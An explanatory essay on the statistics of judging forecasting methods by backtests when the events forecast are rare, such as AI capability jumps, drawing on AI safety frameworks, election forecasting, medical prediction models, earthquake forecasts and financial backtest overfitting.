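# How Much a Spotless Backtest Should Count When Forecasting Rare Events such as AI Capability Jumps

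## What is a backtest, and why do AI forecasts rely on it?

A backtest checks a forecasting method against events whose outcomes are already known. Investors backtest trading rules on old share prices before they risk money on them. Climate scientists check their models against past decades, which they call hindcasting. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use backtests to support claims about what future AI systems will be able to do and when.

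Suppose a forecaster has a method for predicting whether the next AI model in a series will bring a capability jump, which is a rise in measured capability much larger than the earlier trend implied. She applies the method to ten past models, and its yes-or-no answer is right every time. This is a spotless backtest, meaning one with no errors or only negligible ones. For an eleventh model, due next year, the method predicts no jump. How much should the ten correct answers increase anyone's confidence in that prediction?

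The score alone isn't enough to decide, because much depends on how she arrived at the ten answers and how many of the ten models actually brought a jump.

### How the ten answers came about

She may have made prospective forecasts, which are fixed and dated before anyone knows the outcome. In that case, she published a prediction before each release. Strictly speaking, such a record is not a backtest. It is also slow to build, because if the series gets one new model a year, it takes ten years to check ten predictions.

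She may instead have used held-out data, meaning past data that an analyst sets aside while fitting a model and uses only to test it. Suppose she had records of thirty past AI models, worked out her method on twenty of them, and ran it once on the other ten. This is still a backtest because the outcomes already existed, but the ten outcomes played no part in setting the method's numbers. She can easily undo this separation by changing the method after a poor score on the ten and testing it on them again, because she is then fitting it to the data she meant to set aside.

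The record may instead be a retrofitted backtest, which tests a method that someone designed or adjusted while knowing the outcomes it is scored on. Here she looked at all ten models, noticed what the ones with jumps had in common, and wrote a rule to match, so the rule gets ten out of ten. She could have done this honestly and without realizing it, because knowing the outcomes can influence a person's choices unintentionally.

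A report can describe any of these with the same sentence, "The method was right in ten cases out of ten." Real records are also often mixtures. An analyst in 2026 might fit a curve to results up to the end of 2023 and test it on those of 2024 and 2025. The later results were held out from the fitting, but if she picked that type of curve because she had seen how 2024 and 2025 went, the backtest is partly retrofitted. Readers couldn't tell this from the published score, nor could they tell how many other curves she had tried before.

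### Why AI forecasters look backwards

A long record of forecasts made before the outcomes were known would be better evidence than a backtest, but AI forecasters mostly do not have one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for predicting artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Among their main findings is that the field lacks resolved forecasts, which are predictions that can be scored because their outcomes are known. Online forecasting platforms such as Metaculus have good records on short, well-specified questions, but Sarma and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee accuracy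 on events without precedent.

The measurements are short-lived too. Researchers track AI progress mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum and the test can measure little further progress. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark and start a new series of scores.

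Even where measurements exist, they may not cover the same systems. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from the public record but ended up auditing the record instead. Of the 62 AI systems he selected, only seven had both a public estimate of the computing power used in training and a measured time horizon, one of the most-used yardsticks of progress (explained below). His sample therefore has only seven data points for relating the two. A forecaster who needs evidence this year and has so little data will naturally ask how her method would have done in the past.

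### Rare events and base rates

A rare event happens in only a small share of the cases where it could, so a record of past cases holds few or no examples of it. The base rate is how often the event happens in the relevant class of cases, before considering anything specific to the case at hand. In a hypothetical record where 2 of the last 100 model releases brought a capability jump, the base rate would be 2%.

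Somebody who answered "no jump" to all 100 would have been right 98 times without any method. Suppose none of the imagined forecaster's ten models brought a jump. A person who always says no would have given the same ten right answers, so hers are no evidence that her method could spot a jump if one were coming. The same score would be much more impressive if five of the ten had been jumps.

Finding a base rate takes judgement because the forecaster has to choose which events to count. She could count every model release, only releases that used ten times the computing power of the previous model, or only releases from the three largest companies. Each choice gives a different rate. Some of the events people most want to forecast are firsts, such as the first model able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. These have no past instances, so the forecaster has to borrow a base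 rate from events she thinks are similar.

A capability jump also requires a trend to depart from, and it can happen in an ability that models have had for years. If scores on a coding benchmark rise by about 3 points a year and then by 20 in one year, that is a jump. An emergent capability, by contrast, is near zero in smaller models and clearly present in larger ones, so the smaller models show no trend to extend. For example, suppose three models of increasing size all fail at multiplying four-digit numbers, and a fourth, larger still, gets most of them right. Before the fourth model existed, an analyst had only three zeros to extrapolate from.

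### From small models to large ones

Two kinds of claims about AI rely heavily on backtests. The first is that developers can predict a large model's performance from that of smaller ones. To do this, they use a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, training data or computing power. Performance here usually means loss, the error a language model makes in predicting text, so lower is better. The computing power used in a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed.

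In its simplest form the law is a power law:

L = a · C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is the computing power in FLOP, and a and b are numbers the analyst fits to the data. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. As Sarma and colleagues explain, each doubling of a key input improves the output by a consistent fraction.

Suppose three hypothetical training runs of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP end with losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 10%, or about 3% per doubling. If the pattern continues, a run of 10^24 FLOP should end with a loss of about 2.19. A company can use this estimate to decide whether the larger run is worth paying for.

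To backtest the formula, the analyst fits a and b to the smaller runs only, predicts the loss of a large run that has already finished, and compares the prediction with the real loss. If she announces the predicted loss of 2.19 before the large run starts, it is a prospective forecast. The arithmetic and the published graph are the same in both cases.

Most people want to know what a future model will be able to do, and loss is only indirect evidence of that. According to Sarma and colleagues, it is unclear how such measurable quantities relate to general intelligence. So a forecast of abilities from smaller models needs a second step that predicts success at particular tasks from loss or size, and each step needs its own evidence. The second step is especially difficult for emergent capabilities, because the small models all score about zero.

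### From past dates to future ones

The other claim is that forecasters can predict when a capability will arrive by extending a trend over time. In the method Costa describes, a forecaster chooses an indicator, estimates its rate of change, and solves for the date when it crosses a threshold.

A widely used indicator is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in 2025. If skilled people need an hour for tasks that a model completes half the time, the model's 50% time horizon is one hour. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that the trend may since have sped up. A steady doubling has the form

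H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time. Going from one hour to a 40-hour working week takes 5.3 doublings. At seven months each, that is a little over three years. With a doubling time of four months it would be under two.

So the date depends a good deal on which stretch of the past the forecaster extends. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues used the same series of measurements to give two dates for AI agents able to carry out week-long subprojects. They gave the late 2020s if the longer-run trend held, and possibly as soon as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persisted. A backtest looks like a way to choose between them. The forecaster cuts the series off at some past date, extends each trend from there, and sees which comes closer to what followed.

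A trend over time reflects more than a scaling law does, because calendar time stands in for everything that changed, including bigger training runs, better algorithms and more money. Sarma and colleagues put the growth in computing power used to train leading models at roughly four to six times a year since 2010. A forecaster who extends the time trend assumes that all these factors together will keep changing much as they have. Sarma and colleagues state that extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Costa adds that a forecast date is meaningful only if the forecaster has defined the target precisely and the old and new measurements are comparable.

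### Who uses the forecasts

AI companies use these forecasts in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A company typically names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and plans stronger protections for when a model has it.

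Such a plan involves a forecast even if the company gives no dates. Google DeepMind (2024) committed to running "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reaches a critical level, and Google DeepMind (2025) still described these tests as the core of its risk assessment. The required frequency depends on how fast the capability could grow between tests. An early version of Anthropic's policy allowed for this growth with a buffer meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company conceded in October 2024 that it could not make confident predictions across the buffer with its techniques, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary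 later.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which is close to the definition of a capability jump. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if it observed *or expected* improvement in AI capabilities at double the baseline rate, and if the automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling. To set the baseline, Anthropic considers both the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. In the policy's worked example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81-fold. Anthropic needs a trend it trusts to apply this test, and the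 words "or expected" mean that a forecast alone could trigger the threshold.

The European Union has gone further and asks companies to estimate dates. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter lists Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as working group chairs, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it divide each major risk into tiers and must estimate, for each risk, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must justify the estimates and state their assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for companies to adapt, with a section headed "Estimated timelines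 to higher tiers". The European Commission's taskforce of signatories has since discussed merging the companies' estimates into a single industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

The tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* illustrate the kind of event being forecast. A model is in tier 2 for cyberattacks if it gives small organisations a substantial boost, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. A model can reach tier 3 by finding unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turning them into working attacks without human involvement. A company whose best model is in tier 2 would have to estimate when it will have one in tier 3.

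The Code's clause on these estimates sets no standard for how well the forecasting method must have performed in the past. If no company's model has reached the tier in question, there is no earlier crossing to test the method on, so the company can backtest only on related data, such as benchmark scores or the dates when models entered the lower tiers.

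## What does a perfect record over a few cases prove?

Suppose the forecaster with ten correct answers fixed her method before looking at the ten models and tried no others. Suppose also that the outcome of one case had no influence on the next, and that the eleventh model resembles the earlier ten. Even then, her record is compatible with a wide range of hit rates, the share of cases her method would get right in the long run.

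### From ten out of ten to a hit rate

If the hit rate is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is p^n. A method with a hit rate of 90% scores ten out of ten about 35% of the time, and one with a hit rate of 80% still manages it about 11% of the time. Statisticians usually rule out only those values of p that would have made the record very unlikely, with a chance below 5%. Setting p^n equal to 0.05 gives the lower bound:

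p = 0.05^(1/n)

This is 74% for ten out of ten, so a method that is wrong in a quarter of cases could have produced her perfect score.

The bound is the worst hit rate she can't rule out, so it is a poor guess at the real one. For a single estimate she could use the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. He assumed that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n successes, each value gets a weight of p^n, because that is the chance it gave to the record. The weighted average of p is the probability that the next trial also succeeds:

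∫p^(n+1) dp / ∫p^n dp = (n+1)/(n+2)

Ten successes in ten cases give 11/12, or 92%. The formula works as if she had seen one success and one failure before she began.

That starting assumption matters a lot when the record contains no failures. Another common choice, equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure, gives 95.5%. This lowers the estimated chance of an error from 8.3% to 4.5% with the same data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions in this situation. They recommend using whatever is already known about the case.

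The same arithmetic applies to failures. If the failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1−q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n when n is fairly large, which is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, following a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a complication rate of about 10%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff apply the rule to side effects that no patient had in a trial, as regulators require.

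| Cases, all correct | Lower bound on hit rate | Rule of succession | Failure rate not ruled out (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% | 60% (too rough here; exact value 45%) |
| 10 | 74% | 92% | 30% (exact value 26%) |
| 20 | 86% | 95% | 15% |
| 60 | 95% | 98% | 5% |
| 300 | 99% | 99.7% | 1% |

So she would need about 60 correct answers in a row to support a claim of 95% accuracy, and about 300 for 99%. Winkler and his co-authors point out that using a deliberately cautious bound in a later calculation can backfire. For example, if a company planned as though her method failed 26% of the time, it would be treating the worst case as the expected one.

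### Better than which alternative?

A high hit rate is worth little if a much simpler method would have done as well. Statisticians compare two explanations of a record using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is under one than under the other. If a forecaster's true hit rate is 95%, her chance of getting ten out of ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, while the chance for somebody flipping a coin is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 613 to 1 in favour of her method over coin flipping.

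The likelihood ratio multiplies a person's starting odds. A sceptic who initially thought coin-flipping was 100 times more likely than a 95% hit rate should now favour the method by about 6 to 1. Hardly anyone forecasts rare events by flipping a coin, though, so a more serious rival is a forecaster who always says no. If capability jumps have a base rate of 5%, her hit rate is also 95%. The likelihood ratio between her and the method is then 1, because both have a 60% chance of getting ten out of ten.

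The case for the method weakens slightly once we know that none of the ten models brought a jump. "Always no" was certain to score ten out of ten, while a method that raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet cases had a 60% chance of a perfect score. The ratio is 0.6 to 1, which slightly favours "always no".

A perfect score is much stronger evidence when the record includes jumps. This can be seen by comparing a method that is right 95% of the time, whether or not a jump is coming, with random alarms set to go off as often as jumps occurred. If one of the ten models brought a jump, a score of ten out of ten favours the method by about 15 to 1. With two jumps, the same score favours it by about 89 to 1. With five, the ratio is 613 to 1, because the random alarms go off half the time and are as likely to be wrong as right about each model.

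A longer record of a rare event may not help much either. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, a method that always predicts "no event" has a 36% chance of being right twenty years in a row (0.95^20). Only an event can expose that method's flaw, and twenty years contain just one on average. It would take 59 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The useful measure of such a record is the number of events in it, since the number of years or forecasts can be very misleading.

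### How long it takes to find out

US presidential elections come every four years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it would take to tell a skilled forecaster from a pundit who picks winners by flipping a coin. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes, her picks are independent of the pundit's, and each election is independent of the one before. They counted the two as distinguishable once the forecaster had a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit.

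A forecaster who is right 95% of the time meets that standard after six elections, or 24 years. At 85% accuracy, it takes 48 years. At 75%, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight's record over the previous four elections, it takes 96 years. At 55%, it takes 2,236 years.

Grimmer and colleagues also compared forecasters who state probabilities. They imagined a repeated election in which one candidate always has a true 89% chance of winning, and a perfect forecaster who always gives 89%. The perfect forecaster needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone who always gives 50%, and 2,588 years to have the same chance against someone who always gives 85%. So we can identify bad forecasts within a working life, but it is nearly impossible to rank good ones.

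Each election also produces a result in every state, which looks like fifty tests for the price of one. The trouble is that a polling error that misleads a forecaster about one state will often mislead her about others. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for how uncertain her measured accuracy remains:

variance = σ²(1−ρ)/(N·T) + σ²ρ/T

N is the number of states, T is the number of elections, σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and ρ is the correlation between her results in any two states in the same election. Adding states shrinks only the first term. For a single election, the formula makes N states equivalent to N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent cases. If ρ is 0.2, fifty states are equivalent to fewer than five independent cases, and adding more states could never bring the total above five.

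The same thing can happen with AI models. Developers borrow each other's techniques and buy similar chips, so ten models released within a year may all show no jump for the same reason. If ρ were 0.5, the ten would count as fewer than two independent cases. Even with two, the lower bound on the hit rate would be 22%, compared with 74% for ten independent cases.

A large dataset can contain few events, as a recent test on electricity prices shows. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, asked whether forecasts of price spikes in Australia improve when a language model reads the market operator's notices. They froze their models and rules, then scored them once on held-out data from August to October 2026. Forecasting every 15 minutes in five regions over 64 days, they produced 30,720 forecasts for the next hour and another 30,720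 for the next 24 hours.

Only five spikes began in that time, on three days. Lin and colleagues had projected 20 to 34 when they designed the study, using a somewhat different way of counting. Always forecasting "no spike in the next hour" would have been right 99.93% of the time. The main numerical model caught one of the five spikes and raised six false alarms, and adding the language model's reading of the notices changed neither figure. The test could not show whether there was a benefit over 24 hours, because almost all the information came from a few bad days.

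Medical researchers already plan their tests of prediction models around the number of events. They test a model, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of dying, on patients whose data was not used to build it. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and tested six published models on them. They concluded that such a test needs at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more.

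Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such figures as a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the patients. In their worked example, a proper check of a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate needs 949 patients, of whom 408 deteriorate. They also simulated 100 validation studies of that model, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, and assumed that its predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated share who deteriorated still ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies.

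For an event with a 5% chance each year, 100 events would take about 2,000 years. If 2 in every 100 model releases brought a capability jump, 100 jumps would take about 5,000 releases. The 100-event standard is demanding because doctors want to know how accurate a prediction model's percentages are. Showing that a method beats random alarms takes fewer events. But a forecast that a dangerous capability has a 3% chance of arriving this year is useful mainly if the 3% is about right, and checking that takes many events.

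### Would probabilities tell us more?

Counting only hits and misses throws away information, an objection that Andrew Gelman, a statistician who works on election forecasts for *The Economist*, raised to the election study. He argues in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that forecasters predict the margin of victory as well as the winner, and that getting the margin right to within a couple of percentage points is much harder to do by luck than picking the winner. Models based on the economy and the party in office correctly predicted the elections of 1984, 1988, 1992 and 1996, and he thinks it would have been ridiculous to treat 1984 or 1996 as a coin flip.

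Gelman published a reply from Grimmer, Knox and Westwood in the same post, in which they repeated that a forecaster with 85% accuracy would need 48 years to distinguish herself from the coin-flipper. That figure is still based only on picking winners, so it doesn't address Gelman's point about margins. Gelman does agree with them that people can't choose between reasonable forecasts on accuracy alone, because there are too few elections and conditions change from one to the next.

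AI forecasters can use margins too. Someone who predicts a benchmark score of 62 and sees a 63 has shown more than someone who predicted only "no jump". However, ten close predictions in ordinary years are evidence about ordinary progress. They don't show how often the method would be badly wrong, as it would be in a jump. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) makes a similar point about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens. A forecast can pass the usual checks, which measure calibration over all outcomes together, and still be unreliable for extremes, so the paper proposes a separate check for them.

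She could also replace her "no" with a probability, such as 5%. Two common ways to score it are:

Brier score = (f − o)²
log score = ln(the probability given to what happened)

Here f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower Brier scores and higher log scores are better. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

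An expected score is an average over many possible records, but in a single record with no events, the lowest forecast always scores best under both rules. Suppose one forecaster gives 5% every year for twenty quiet years and another gives 0.1%. Their average Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.000001. The log score measures likelihood, and the record is 2.7 times as likely under the 0.1% forecast as under the 5% forecast. Yet if the true chance was 5% every year, there would still be a 36% chance of twenty quiet years.

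Suppose the event happens in year 21. The forecaster who said 5% gave it 50 times the probability her rival did, so the whole record now favours her by about 18 to 1, although the first twenty years favoured her rival. Her lead in average Brier score is much smaller, at 0.045 against 0.048.

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) considers an event with a true 10% chance. Always forecasting 0% gives an expected Brier score of 0.100, and always forecasting 25% gives 0.1125. Lower is better, so the 0% forecast scores better. Jewson finds this absurd, because the 0% forecast rules out something that happens one time in ten.

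Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) state in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, for any event with a true chance below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true chance. They use a true chance of 1 in 1,000 as their example, similar to one estimate for a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009. With that true chance, a forecast of zero would have a better expected score than a forecast of 3 in 1,000.

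Jewson recommends scoring by likelihood instead, as the log score does. If a forecaster says 0% and the event happens, her log score is minus infinity, and no later forecasts can raise it. That seems a sensible penalty when false reassurance could lead to deaths. But Jewson goes too far in saying that the 25% forecast scores better in every sample, because even under the log score, a 0% forecast gets a perfect score until the event happens.

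Both rules still need events to tell forecasts apart. Serafini and colleagues compared two earthquake models across 10,000 places. One gave each place a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake, and the other gave a third of that. If the higher figure is true, about ten earthquakes should occur, but the test still has a 79% chance of ending undecided under the Brier score and a 70% chance under the log score. If the lower figure is true, the chance of ending undecided is about 85% under both. So even 10,000 scored forecasts would usually fail to settle a threefold disagreement about the risk.

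### Judging forecasters only after disasters

Although the quiet years carry so little information, it is a mistake to ignore them and judge forecasters only on dramatic events. As Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster does best by always predicting one. In the earlier example of 100 model releases with two jumps, someone who predicted a jump every time would have a spotless record on the two jumps, and her 98 false alarms would not count.

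Lerch and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew everything anyone could know in advance. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large error when most outcomes lay between −2 and 2. Over all the cases, the average error was 0.64 for the well-informed forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the well-informed forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16, so the extremist looked better.

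The well-informed forecaster had done nothing wrong in those cases. Extreme outcomes are partly bad luck, which nobody can predict, so even an excellent forecast will usually look too mild if we judge it only on those outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias in a shop that checks its demand forecast for strawberries only when they sell out by midday.

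This way of judging can have serious consequences for forecasters. Lerch and colleagues recount that economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 and upheld a reduced sentence for the official. A forecaster who has watched such a trial has good reason to exaggerate the next risk. Someone forecasting AI capability jumps could face the same incentive if people remember only who warned of a jump that happened.

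One remedy is a weighted scoring rule, which gives extra weight to extreme outcomes but still scores every forecast, including false alarms. It can't make up for having few extreme events in the record, though, and Lerch and colleagues give theoretical reasons to think that the ordinary log score is better at telling two forecasts apart.

Another remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. An evaluator would collect every case in which the forecaster gave a 20% chance of a jump and check whether a jump followed in about a fifth of them. This is fair to both cautious and alarmist forecasters, but it needs plenty of cases at each probability level. If the forecaster gave 20% only five times, and the true risk was 20% each time, there would still be a 33% chance of seeing no jumps.

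## How many models were tried before one looked perfect?

The likelihood ratio of 613 to 1 in favour of the forecaster's method holds only if she tried no others. Suppose she tested 1,000 methods on the ten past models and told people about the best one. If all 1,000 were no better than coin flips, each had a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring ten out of ten. The chance that at least one of them managed it is

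1 − (1 − 1/1024)^1000 ≈ 62%

So she would more likely than not have a perfect score to report, even though none of her methods works.

### How a search weakens the evidence

Suppose that one of the 1,000 methods has a true hit rate of 95% and the other 999 are coin flips. The chance of at least one perfect score rises to 85%, which is only about 1.4 times the chance without a good method. A sceptic who started at 100 to 1 against the collection containing a good method should therefore still be at more than 70 to 1 against after learning that some method scored ten out of ten.

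Even if the forecaster knew that exactly one of the 1,000 methods was good, she couldn't be sure that a method with a perfect score was the good one. The good method has a 40% chance of getting at least one case wrong, and the coin flips together produce about one perfect score on average. If she picked at random from the methods with perfect scores, she would pick the good one about 45% of the time.

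Getting a perfect score by chance takes far fewer tries when jumps are rare. If one of the ten models brought a jump, a method that raises random alarms 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of a perfect score, which is why ten out of ten favoured a 95%-accurate method by about 15 to 1. But twenty of these random methods have a 55% chance of producing at least one perfect score. Swapping one of them for the accurate method raises this to 81%, so a perfect score among the twenty favours the accurate method being included by only about 1.5 to 1.

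*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a fraud that works the same way. An investment manager emails a large number of people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. He then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. If he starts with 10,240 people, after ten months ten of them will have seen only correct forecasts, and they won't know about the other 10,230.

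Honest forecasters can together produce the same result by accident. If a thousand analysts each test one method and readers hear only about the most successful, that method is still the best of a thousand.

### Forking paths

A forecaster may also have searched among models without realizing it. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem arises even when a researcher runs a single analysis. The forking paths are the defensible choices of data, model and definition she could have made, whether or not she tried them. If she chooses after seeing the data, she can arrive at an analysis that works without trying any others.

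Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the analyst's choices. If she fixed φ in advance, the usual probabilities apply. If she would have chosen differently with different data, the test is T(y; φ(y)), and the usual probabilities are wrong even though she calculated only one number. Researchers often say in their defense that they didn't run many tests and pick the best. Gelman and Loken believe them, but don't think this makes the probabilities right.

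Gelman and Loken give the example of a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who claimed to have found evidence of extrasensory perception. In his first experiment, 100 students guessed where pictures would appear on a screen, and did better than chance with erotic pictures but not with others. Bem replied to critics that he had predicted this from earlier research and had not gone looking for patterns. Gelman and Loken accept his account of his motives, but point out that he could have fitted many other results to the same theory, such as a difference between men and women, or worse-than-chance guesses for the erotic pictures.

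The same can easily happen with capability jumps. Suppose a model gained 9 points on one benchmark and 16 on another, and the forecaster counts any gain above 10 points as a jump. Her method predicted no jump. She looks into the second benchmark, finds that some of its questions had leaked online, and reasonably decides to use the first, which agrees with her method. If her method had predicted a jump, she might have used the second benchmark without ever checking for leaks. Her one backtest could therefore have been spotless whichever prediction the method made.

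Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise people for what they would have done with data they never saw, because anyone who relies on a p-value is already reasoning about such data. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. The same argument applies to the 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing ten cases correctly. Gelman and Loken add that multiple choices would be much less of a problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. A forecaster with ten past models lacks at least the large sample.

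### How long must a backtest be?

Financial researchers have developed several corrections for this problem, because a computer can test millions of trading rules on the same share prices. Most use the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free return by 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

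A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1/√y over y years. Bailey and colleagues calculate how good the best of N independent, unskilled strategies will look on average:

expected best ≈ m(N)/√y
m(N) = (1 − γ)·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With ten strategies and one year of data, the highest measured Sharpe ratio will average about 1.57, even if every strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero.

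Solving for y gives the minimum backtest length in years. This is how much data an investor needs to keep the expected best ratio from luck alone down to a chosen level R:

minimum length ≈ (m(N)/R)² < 2·ln(N)/R²

With R set at 1, two years of data allow about 7 tries and five years allow 45. A thousand tries would need nearly 11 years. The requirement grows slowly with the number of tries, but it is lenient, because a search among models with no skill will still reach the chosen level on average when the backtest is exactly the minimum length. Bailey and colleagues call the requirement necessary but not sufficient.

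A similar calculation works for yes-or-no forecasts. If half of all models bring jumps, fifteen cases are enough to keep the chance that at least one of 1,000 coin-flipping methods gets a perfect score below 5%. Suppose instead that one model in twenty brings a jump, and that 1,000 methods each raise alarms at random 5% of the time. With 40 cases and two jumps, there is a 30% chance that at least one method gets every case right. With 60 cases and three jumps, the chance is under 1%. If the record contains no jumps, no number of cases is enough.

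### The probability of backtest overfitting

Overfitting means matching the accidents of past data instead of patterns that will continue. In Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, the same team propose a way to measure it from the results of all the strategies a researcher tried. They define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the strategy with the best results on one set of data will do worse than the median strategy on another. They estimate it as follows:

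1. Put the results in a table, with a column for each strategy and a row for each period.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Choose eight blocks as the training half and leave the other eight as the test half. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each of them, find the strategy that did best in the training half, and see where it ranks among all the strategies in the test half.
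5. Count how often this winner ranks below the median in the test half. The share of such cases is the estimate.

Bailey and colleagues tested 8,800 trading rules on made-up share prices that moved at random for about four years. The rules differed in the day of the month to buy or sell, how long to hold, and when to cut losses. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored how many rules had been tried gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. But the estimated probability of overfitting was 55%. They then added a real monthly pattern to another random series. The best rule's Sharpe ratio looked only slightly better, at 1.54, but the estimated probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

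The estimate will be too low if a researcher leaves her failures out of the table. It can be high even when all the strategies are good, if they perform about equally well, because the strategy that wins in one half of the data then does no better than the rest in the other half. It also can't predict a change in conditions after the data ends, which is what worries people about capability jumps.

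Estimating the probability of overfitting this way also works poorly with ten yes-or-no cases. Of 1,000 methods that guess by coin flip, about 31 will get any given five cases right, so many methods will tie for first place in every training half. The estimate then depends on how the analyst breaks ties. It will be zero if she favours the method that got all ten cases right, because that method also comes top in every test half, and close to 50% if she breaks ties at random. If only two of the ten cases are jumps, 44% of the equal splits also put both jumps in the same half, leaving none in the other.

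### Discounting the score

Another approach is to keep the original backtest and reduce its score. The deflated Sharpe ratio, proposed by David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado, does this by estimating the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is higher than the best ratio expected from luck alone in N tries. It also accounts for the length of the record and for returns that aren't normally distributed. The adjustment for non-normal returns matters because a strategy with small, steady gains and rare, ruinous losses can have an excellent Sharpe ratio for years.

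*Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) presents an online tool that searches for the best trading rule and reports its deflated Sharpe ratio, a probability that analysts would usually want to be at least 0.95. In a sample run on random prices, the winning rule had a ratio of 0.37 and then lost money on new data.

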